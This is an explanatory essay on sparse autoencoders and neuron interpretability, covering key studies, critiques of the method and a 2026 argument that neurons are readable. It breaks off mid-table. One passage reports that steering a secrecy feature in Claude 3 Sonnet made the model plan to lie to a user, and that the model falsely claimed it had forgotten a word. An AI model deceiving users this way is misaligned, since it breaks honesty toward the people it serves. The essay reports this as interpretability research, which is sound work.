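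The table also shows a side effect of the penalty. An activation of 1.8 for A has a lower loss than the more accurate 2, so the SAE learns to understate how strongly each feature is present. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this shrinkage and several designs that reduce it. The TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps the *k* largest activations for each input. With *k* = 1, it would keep A at its full value of 2. Researchers can then set the number of active features directly, but a full stop gets as many as the most complicated word in a text. The JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each entry and sets activations below it to zero. It penalises the number of active entries rather than the size of their activations.

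More powerful algorithms for this problem exist, but Bricken and colleagues avoided them, partly because such algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder does the same simple arithmetic as an MLP layer, so a later layer of the model could plausibly detect the same features.

The loss has no term for whether people can understand a feature. "You aren't training it to be interpretable", as a researcher named Gujral explains in MIT CSAIL's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, but rewarding sparsity turns out to make features interpretable.

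An SAE describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model computes them. A transcoder addresses this by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input, using a sparse dictionary. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes such a transcoder from a cross-layer transcoder, which also predicts each feature's contribution to later MLP layers. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how Claude finds the opposite of "small". A crosscoder uses one dictionary to rebuild activations from several places, such as different layers, so that a feature spread over them can have a single entry.

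### From a numbered direction to a label

A newly trained dictionary is a list of numbered, unlabelled directions. To label a direction, researchers usually start with the texts that activate it most strongly. For one direction in Bricken and colleagues' study, these were texts in Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of the training tokens.

A feature's strongest activations may not show everything it responds to, so the researchers also looked at weaker ones. Arabic script made up 98 per cent of the tokens on which this feature was strongly active, but only 25 per cent of those on which it was barely active. The feature was also inactive on some Arabic text, including several uses of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature was active instead.

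Large dictionaries have too many entries for people to label by hand, so a language model describes the entries and tests the descriptions, much as GPT-4 did for GPT-2's neurons.

The final step is to change a feature's value and see how the model's output changes. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed various features at high values, and the model produced text that matched the features' labels. These effects are useful evidence because the SAE was trained only on activations, without the model's predictions.

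### Features and neurons in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features, eight times the number of neurons. Of these features, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million examples, and 292 were so rarely active that the researchers left them out of the analysis.

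To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers scored examples without knowing which they came from. The scores depended on how specific an explanation was and how well it matched both the examples and the words that the feature or neuron made more likely. The researchers divided each feature's or neuron's activity into ranges and scored each range separately, instead of using only the strongest examples. The median range of a feature's activity scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron. The researchers regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable.

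This is a large difference, but the comparison covered only 412 ranges from 162 features and neurons, and the rater was on the team that developed the method. An automated test also favoured features, but by a smaller margin. Claude predicted from a description alone whether a feature or neuron made a particular word more likely. Its predictions were correct 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

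An observer studying neurons one at a time could miss the Arabic feature. The researchers searched the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one example across all the neurons. The neuron that best matched the feature's activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction is spread over many neurons, with substantial weights on at least 27.

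Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions the dictionary captured. They replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstructions and compared the model's predictions with those it made with no MLP output. The dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5 per cent. These figures include features that nobody had managed to explain, so the readable proportion is probably lower.

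### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is much simpler than any chatbot, and many researchers doubted that the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic then offered to the public. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals. About 65 per cent of the largest SAE's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that were.

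One of these is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly mention the bridge, while texts that activate it less strongly include ones about other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The researchers asked a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the label fitted about 1,000 examples, and it gave high ratings to those that strongly activated the feature. They also entered the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and this feature had the highest average activation in each of the languages tested. Photographs of the bridge also activated it, although the SAE was trained only on text.

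To see what the feature does, the researchers fixed it at ten times the highest activation they had observed. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had labeled the feature only by looking at what activates it, so the result is good evidence that the feature also affects what the model writes about. As with the antonym swaps, though, the activation was far above its normal range.

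Some features are more abstract. One became active at the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a short program, but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active for similar mistakes in three programming languages, and for division by zero and invalid inputs. Templeton and colleagues therefore concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they raised its activation, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they made it strongly negative, the model responded to a program with a real error by giving the output that the corrected program would have produced.

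Other features correspond to intermediate steps in an answer. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then set each active feature to zero to see which ones made the model favour Sacramento over Albany. The five with the largest effects represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. Most would have been hard to find by looking for the most active features, because the California feature ranked only 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. When the question asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as one would expect. Templeton and colleagues say they chose a favourable example. For some other prompts, the important features reflected only the wording of the question or the answer itself.

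The dictionaries also contain features for secrecy, manipulation and biding one's time. Fixing the secrecy feature at five times its observed maximum made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user. In another test, a user asked the model to forget a word. A transformer cannot do this, but the model claimed it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers fixed that feature at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it.

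These features do not show that the model is deceptive, because a model trained on many stories of betrayal needs to represent betrayal to predict them. Knowing when such a feature becomes active would be more useful, but Templeton and colleagues left most of that work to later research.

For a few of these cases, they also tried finding a direction more simply, by subtracting the model's average activations on examples without a concept from those on examples with it. Using the same few examples that had led them to an SAE feature, they could not interpret the resulting directions and usually could not steer the model with them. With more examples, this method might have worked as well as the SAE, since Sofroniew and colleagues later found effective emotion directions by averaging over many stories. The SAE's clearer advantage is that researchers don't have to guess the right concept beforehand.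 With an SAE, they would not have had to assume that Othello-GPT represents pieces as black and white, as researchers did when they trained the first probes on it.

Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in the data. The researchers estimated from this pattern that finding a feature for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature by combining broader ones, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

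### Open dictionaries and their use by 2026

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude's activations, but they can study models whose weights are public. Training SAEs for a large model is expensive, so several developers now release SAEs they have already trained. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection from Google that covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. The widest SAEs have about a million features, and the collection also includes transcoders and crosscoders. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

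*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 features active at a time. In one example, a Qwen model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English question. The developers ranked the features active during the answer, found a strong one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English. Almost all of these SAEs come from base models, which predict text and have had no assistant training. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds SAEs for the instruction-following versions of Qwen3.

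Anthropic still uses SAEs to investigate worrying behavior in its own models. Its researchers look for important features in records of conversations and then monitor those features in other conversations. This is difficult in practice because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern only grammar or particular words.

In June 2026, Anthropic described an experiment that averages the residual stream over a whole message and trains an SAE on the averages. One message wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature of the new one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the new SAE's features better as a full description of a message 77 per cent of the time. But it picked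 the right message out of ten 74 per cent of the time with the new features, compared with 95 per cent with the ordinary ones. Averaging makes the overall character of a message easier to see but loses detail.

### Images, robots and proteins

An SAE needs only activation vectors, so researchers can use it on networks other than language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that several kinds of image network have interpretable features, and that some of these features can steer an image generator. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a TopK SAE with 2,048 features to a robot-control model to look for patterns that distinguish successful attempts at a task from failures.

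Proteins are a particularly useful test because biologists have already catalogued many of their properties. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from these chains much as an ordinary language model learns from text. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that can also predict how proteins fold. Its developers trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, and compared the features' activity on 100,000 proteins with more than 9,000 known properties. In one version of the model, 13.7 per cent of the working features matched a property closely enough to be labeled, against 1.1 per cent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labeled features detect a family of proteins or a recognisable section of the chain.

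A looser standard can give a much higher proportion. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a dictionary of the same size from a protein model with 6 billion weights. GPT-5 agents wrote a biological description for each of the 16,384 features, including 2,984 for sites where other molecules bind. The two figures come from different models and measure different things. A language model can write a plausible description of almost any set of examples, whereas a match with a catalogue has to pass a numerical test. That test can be too strict, because it rejects any feature that responds to a real property biologists have not yet catalogued.

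## Whether the features found belong to the network or to the method

An SAE will describe activations with a few dictionary entries whatever network they come from. Text is full of patterns that are rare and easy to name, such as individual words, so an SAE might find readable features even in a network that has learned nothing. Its dictionary would reflect patterns in language and the method used, but not what the network has learned to represent. Most tests of this worry compare SAEs with something that ought to be worse, such as a random network, a random dictionary or a much simpler tool. SAEs often do better by less than one would expect, and sometimes they do worse.

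### Features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge which marked words in a text would activate the feature. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

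In the control, the descriptions were almost useless. But in the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained original. The gap between trained and random models was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can have readable features because a word such as "trainers" always enters it as the same vector. If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions, **x** = Σ aᵢ**d**ᵢ, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

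W**x** = Σ aᵢ(W**d**ᵢ)

The directions change, but the same few strengths aᵢ still describe the result, so an SAE can find the new directions. One feature from an untrained network responded to "trainers", and another to "papers".

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each feature, which the scores did not reflect. In trained models, this number grew in later layers, while in random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A high average score is therefore not good evidence that features were learned, though some of the features that score well may still have been. Features for single words are the most suspect, because random models produce them too.

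Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Chess is a useful comparison because important ideas in the game, such as a fork, need not correspond to rare tokens.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary has a detector, which determines what activates it, and a direction, which it adds to the rebuilt vector. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 entries on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions. One had fixed random directions, another had fixed random detectors, and in the third, training could move the directions only a limited distance from their random starting points.

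The table gives results for one SAE design. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature to recognise, for example, a person's profession or the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test copies selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

| Version of the SAE | Variation accounted for | Probing | Editing |
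|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Detectors fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across several layers, models and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 of probing and 20 of 30 of editing.

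The version with near-random directions is also less random than it sounds. Its detectors could learn anything, and its directions only had to keep a dot product of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction made of 0.8 parts random vector and 0.6 parts real feature meets this condition, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and can still carry a lot of information about the feature.

This matters for the label scores, where the same version averaged 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAE. A label describes what activates a feature, which depends on the detector, so random detectors are the stricter control for labels. In the version with random detectors, only about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

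The probing result is harder to dismiss. With random directions, the best single feature predicted a concept nearly as well as the best one in a trained dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Finding a feature that predicts a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated that concept. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

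### Whether training finds the same features twice

Nobody has a list of a real model's features to check an SAE's dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of entries and set it to use the right number at a time. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (one found only 3 of the 3,200), although the reconstructions from these three designs accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations.

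The researchers then made some directions much more common than others, as in real text. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the other three SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones. Each of the four still accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has found the right directions.

The test is harsh in one respect, because its features interfere strongly with each other. Interference grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of active features to dimensions, which gives about 0.45 times a feature's own strength here, compared with 0.26 if 160 features are active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. But the artificial features were independent of each other, which should make them easier to separate than real ones. The TopK design's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where versions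 with random parts again came close to the trained one.

If many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, repeated training should give different features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs of the same design, trained with different random seeds, shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5 per cent of its training, one SAE already accounted for 80 per cent of the variation, compared with 86 per cent at the end, while most of its directions had barely moved from their random starting points. This may help explain the differences between seeds, since a direction's starting point may partly determine which feature it comes to represent.

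Features that do not recur across runs may still be real. The largest dictionary trained on Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many of the London boroughs that the model could name, and another run might have found some of them. Two dictionaries can also divide the same material differently, for instance by sorting paintings by country or by century. A feature's absence from one dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks it. Still, a feature that appears in several runs is more convincing than one that appears in only one.

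### Splitting, absorption and false discoveries

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it contains. A small dictionary may have a single entry for punctuation, while a larger one has separate entries for commas and full stops. Researchers call this feature splitting. Neither dictionary is wrong, but the number of features each contains depends on the researchers' choice of size as well as on the network.

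Feature absorption is more troublesome, because it makes a good label false in particular cases. Suppose that a model marks words beginning with S along (1, 0) and the word "short" along (0, 1). The activation vector for "short" is then (1, 1). An SAE can describe it in two ways:

| Direction of the "short" entry | Activation of "begins with S" | Activation of "short" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
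| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both descriptions rebuild the vector exactly, but an SAE trained with a penalty on total activation will tend to learn the second. The entry for "begins with S" is then active for other words that begin with S but not for "short", because the narrower entry has absorbed its role. Absorption may also explain why the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model missed some uses of the prefix "al-". It is a problem for anyone who monitors a single feature, because the feature can stay inactive in cases specific enough to have their own entries.

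Combining several features can make up for some of these faults. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when a group of SAE features can pick out exactly that set by all being active together. They prove that in SAEs with ordinary rectifiers, however large the dictionary, a group of features can do this only if no other example lies between members of the set or inside the region they enclose. For example, if a network represents temperature along a line from cold to hot, one feature can pick out "hot", but no such group can pick out "extreme", because mild temperatures lie between the two ends.

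Another danger is that a search through thousands of features will turn up matches for almost anything. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applies a statistical method for controlling such false discoveries to an SAE for the smallest Pythia model. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which is correlated with the other features much as the original is but carries no extra information about the property under study. It then gives the features and their knockoffs to a classifier, and keeps a feature only if the classifier relies on it much more than on its knockoff.

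The property tested was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, the method kept 129, with a target of no more than 10 per cent false discoveries. The test shows only that the method did not select the other 75 per cent for sentiment, though Enkhbayar describes them as noise or spurious correlations. A feature that accurately tracked dates would also be rejected. The classifier also tends to use few features, so it can leave out one that largely duplicates another. The 10 per cent figure is itself approximate, because the method assumes that activations follow a bell curve, whereas many SAE features are zero on a large share of inputs.

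### What activates a feature and what it causes

Labels based on what activates a feature leave out the effect of its direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) compare each feature's detector and direction with the vectors a language model uses for words. Comparing the detector indicates which input words would activate the feature, and comparing the direction indicates which output words the feature makes more likely.

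The researchers counted a feature as having a clear meaning if the ten output words it promoted most were similar in spelling and in the model's word vectors, and if its effect was concentrated on a few words. One feature that passed promoted "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average, 24 per cent of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26 per cent in Gemma-2-9B passed. These percentages depend on cutoffs set at the median of one layer, so they do not measure how much of the model is readable.

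The features that passed had the predicted effects. When Liu and Deng removed one, the score of its top word typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a feature of similar strength that had failed the test. Removing the feature that passed caused the larger change in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, early features were easy to identify by the words that activate them, and late features by the words they favour. A label based on only one of these sets of words can therefore miss what is distinctive about a feature.

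Features that respond to similar text and make similar words more likely can still have different effects. Anthropic's May 2026 update describes two such features, which respond to text about the colour green. Both are active when a Claude model reads a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second connects to later features for the numerical codes that web designers use for colours. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

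To test whether these connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 from examples of activating text alone and 0.381 when it also saw the later connections. Adding the words each feature favours improved the score to 0.355. The examples alone were bound to do badly, because the researchers had chosen features that looked alike, and ten groups is a very small sample. But the green features show that a label can accurately describe when a feature is active and still mislead about what it does in a particular answer.

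### Whether SAEs do useful work

If an SAE separates a model's real features, it should make practical tasks easier, but the results have been disappointing. Chanin cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression when training examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. Other researchers found that steering with SAE features worked less well than prompting the model or using the difference between average activations. Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions on a safety-related task.

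These comparisons are fair when someone knows which concept to look for and has labeled examples of it. They are weaker evidence about the search for concepts that nobody has thought to label. Even so, if an SAE had cleanly separated the right features, a few of them should have been very good inputs for a classifier.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, asked whether SAEs with more readable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured how well a language model's descriptions of its features predicted when those features would be active. They then steered the model with 100 of the SAE's features and had another language model score the output for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

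The rank correlation between readability and steering was 0.298, which means that in a random pair of these SAEs, the more readable one steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no relationship. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 features active per token, and seemed to disappear in those with 500 or more.

Many features hardly steer the model at all, so Wang and colleagues also selected features by their effects. They strengthened one feature at a time, measured how much the model's confidence in its next word changed, and kept features that caused large changes. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13–0.17 to 0.29–0.40 on a scale from 0 to 2. This may overstate the gain somewhat, because they also kept the best-performing set of features for each SAE. Among the selected features, the correlation between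 steering and readability fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

An SAE can therefore be much more useful than a test on random features suggests, but people cannot find its useful features by choosing those with the clearest labels. This counts against the idea that more readable features give better control. The two green features make this result less surprising, because the readability score measures what activates a feature, while steering depends on what the feature causes.

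### Circles, curves and faint features

Even a perfect SAE would have trouble with features that are not single directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026) cites several studies of concepts that occupy more than one dimension or lie on curved surfaces. Suppose, for example, that a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle in two dimensions, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78), so the first coordinate alone is not enough to distinguish them. With both coordinates, moving three days ahead from any day is a rotation of 3/7 of a full turn.

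An SAE could describe this circle with seven accurately labelled entries, one for each day, but these would hide the order of the days and the rotation the network uses to compute with them. A similar problem could arise if the network stored a count of the characters in a line of text along a curve. An SAE might split the curve into entries such as "around 20 characters" and "around 30", and an observer would have to notice that these belong together. In such cases, the division into separate features is partly a product of the method, although the information in them comes from the network.

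Faint features pose a different problem. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 ones and zeros. The easy property was the value of one number, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new lists, so the two properties were equally important to their output.

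However, the easy property accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the layer's activations along the two main directions of variation, the points formed two clusters that depended only on the easy property. An observer might have concluded that the network computed only that property. Teaching the network the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. They found similar biases in image networks and transformers, though some combinations of network design and task weakened or reversed them.

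SAEs are exposed to this bias because their training rewards them for accounting for variation. Suppose that a feature contributes an amount *a* along a direction perpendicular to everything else, and that an SAE has an entry for it with activation *f*. With a penalty of λ, this entry adds

(*a* − *f*)² + λ*f*

to the loss. The lowest value comes at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a feature that moves the activations by less than 0.2 would therefore get no entry, even if the model's answer depended on it entirely.

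### How far to trust the tests

Some of the poor results may come from the tests rather than the SAEs. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, partly by running the same test repeatedly on the same SAE with different random seeds. For single-feature probing on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary with random directions scored only 0.03 below the trained one on this kind of test, so one run of each might not have revealed a real difference.

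Two of the tests failed badly. Both judge an SAE by removing selected features and measuring the effect on probes. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE was trained longer. Chanin also tried one of them on artificial data with known features, where a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The audit then compared four very similar SAEs, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 measures could distinguish them with any confidence, and four of the seven measured basic reconstruction.

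Probing was more trustworthy on the artificial data, where its scores generally rose with the match between an SAE's features and the true ones. The most reliable version used 113 datasets instead of 5, which suggests better tests are possible. But almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on one easy probing task, although their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check label scores this way, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

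Tests for image networks have similar problems. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the label score to images by having a model caption small patches of each image for a language model to work from. They checked the method in a study with human participants and compared its scores with the usual measures, such as reconstruction, sparsity and how similar a feature's images are. The usual measures did not agree with one another or with the label score, so an SAE that does well on one of them may be no easier for people to understand.

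When average scores are this unreliable, evidence about particular kinds of feature is more valuable. Some SAE features are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and a few on more than half, even though the method is designed to be sparse. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) classifies these features and finds that some track position in the text and others are related to how uncertain the model's prediction is. Earlier studies had already found both kinds of information in language models, so these features are unlikely to be just products of the SAE's training.

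## The 2026 case that neurons are readable after all

Sparse autoencoders rest on the premise that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, disputed that premise in a 26,000-word essay. He had helped produce the evidence for it as a co-author of the 2020 study of InceptionV1 and as the founder of OpenAI's project to describe GPT-2's neurons. If he is right, researchers can study a network without training a second one to untangle it. They would also worry less that the units they study are artifacts of the method, since neurons are part of the network itself.

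Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial stake in it. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Tests by people outside Goodfire are therefore especially valuable.

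### Two old examples, read again

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report on the essay. In 2020 he and his co-authors looked for such a common feature and concluded there was none.

Both readings may be partly right. A common shape could explain how one neuron came to respond to two kinds of object, even if the neuron later learned details of each that have nothing to do with a V. Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing the network V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars. A weak response from the neuron would mean the V shape explains how the neuron developed better than it explains what the neuron responds to now.

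Cammarata also disputes the original reading of the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature spreads over neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. On that reading, some later neuron must have weights that pick out this particular combination and recover "car" from it. Cammarata now says that no such neuron exists. He attributes the mixture to ordinary generalisation and composition. For example, a neuron for bodies in a certain pose could respond to both dogs and cars without hiding either.

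He adds that this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another. This seriously weakens the original case, but the case no longer depends on InceptionV1. In the Pythia language models, three neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases together identified "social security" almost perfectly. That result shows that an observer can read the combination, but Cammarata's challenge is to show that a later part of the network uses it too.

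### A retrained image model

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, and kept its size and training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in the retrained network are easily interpretable. He attributes the original difficulty to an architecture that overloaded the later layers, and to weak tools that made those layers look even less coherent.

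This comparison is the essay's best evidence against superposition as an explanation for why InceptionV1 was hard to read. The number of neurons did not change, so a shortage of them cannot be the main reason.

Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A single neuron covers many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons cover particular kinds in the larger ones. Kinds of car look alike, so a network loses less by merging them than by merging unrelated things. The toy models of superposition might suggest a different result, because they packed rare features together and each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is rare, but the features in those models were independent of each other, unlike kinds of car.

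It is less certain how far this result applies to language models, because a network that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes has far fewer distinct things to store than one that must predict text about millions of people, places and products. Retraining InceptionV1 in its original form still produces messy deep layers, so anyone who must inspect an existing network may find it hard to read for reasons unrelated to superposition.

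### How one neuron grows several meanings

Cammarata followed some of the least legible neurons in the original architecture during training, and saw them expand into neighbouring territory. He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. His example from a language model has three stages:

1. The neuron detects the letters "iy".
2. It comes to detect "diy", which contains those letters.
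3. It comes to detect "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

An observer who saw only the finished neuron might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated meanings, while someone who knew about "diy" would see the connection. Under superposition, by contrast, the network could have combined features in many almost equally good ways, so knowing one of a neuron's features would tell us little about the others.

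The danger is that a determined observer can find a chain of associations between almost any two things. "Cat" leads to "whiskers", then to "beard", then to "barber". The training record offers some protection against false chains, because recursive generalization implies that a neuron responds to the middle of the chain before the far end. If a neuron responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", this explanation would fail. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has watched neurons grow.

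Even where he is right, a short label may not be enough. A full description of this neuron has to include all three stages, and someone monitoring the model for text about home repairs would get false alarms from words that merely contain "iy".

### Neuron poles and the 90 per cent figure

The essay's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. His OpenAI project had found only about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

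A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many recent language models, known as SwiGLU neurons, compute two weighted sums of their inputs, a gate *g* and a second value *u*, and multiply them after passing the gate through a smooth function:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector **w** to the residual stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so the neuron is strongly active only when the gate is open, meaning that *g* is positive. The sign of *u* then determines the pole:

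| Gate *g* | Second value *u* | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7**w** |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7**w** |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Very little |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Very little |

A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations push the model in opposite directions and can occur in unrelated contexts, so it is reasonable to describe them separately. But a neuron whose positive pole responds to French and whose negative pole responds to football scores then counts as two clean poles rather than one polysemantic neuron.

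For this and other reasons, the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure how much more readable models have become. The GPT-2 figure counts neurons whose short descriptions explained more than half of the variation in their activations. The Qwen figure allows related offshoots, treats the poles separately, and comes from a newer model studied with better tools.

What counts as one job also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the observer ignores it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is active on 1,000 words: 20 about the *Titanic* with an activation of 10, 180 about other voyages with an activation of 4, and 800 about steam engines with an activation of 1. Three reasonable rules give different answers:

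| Activations counted | Words | What the neuron seems to detect |
|---|---|---|
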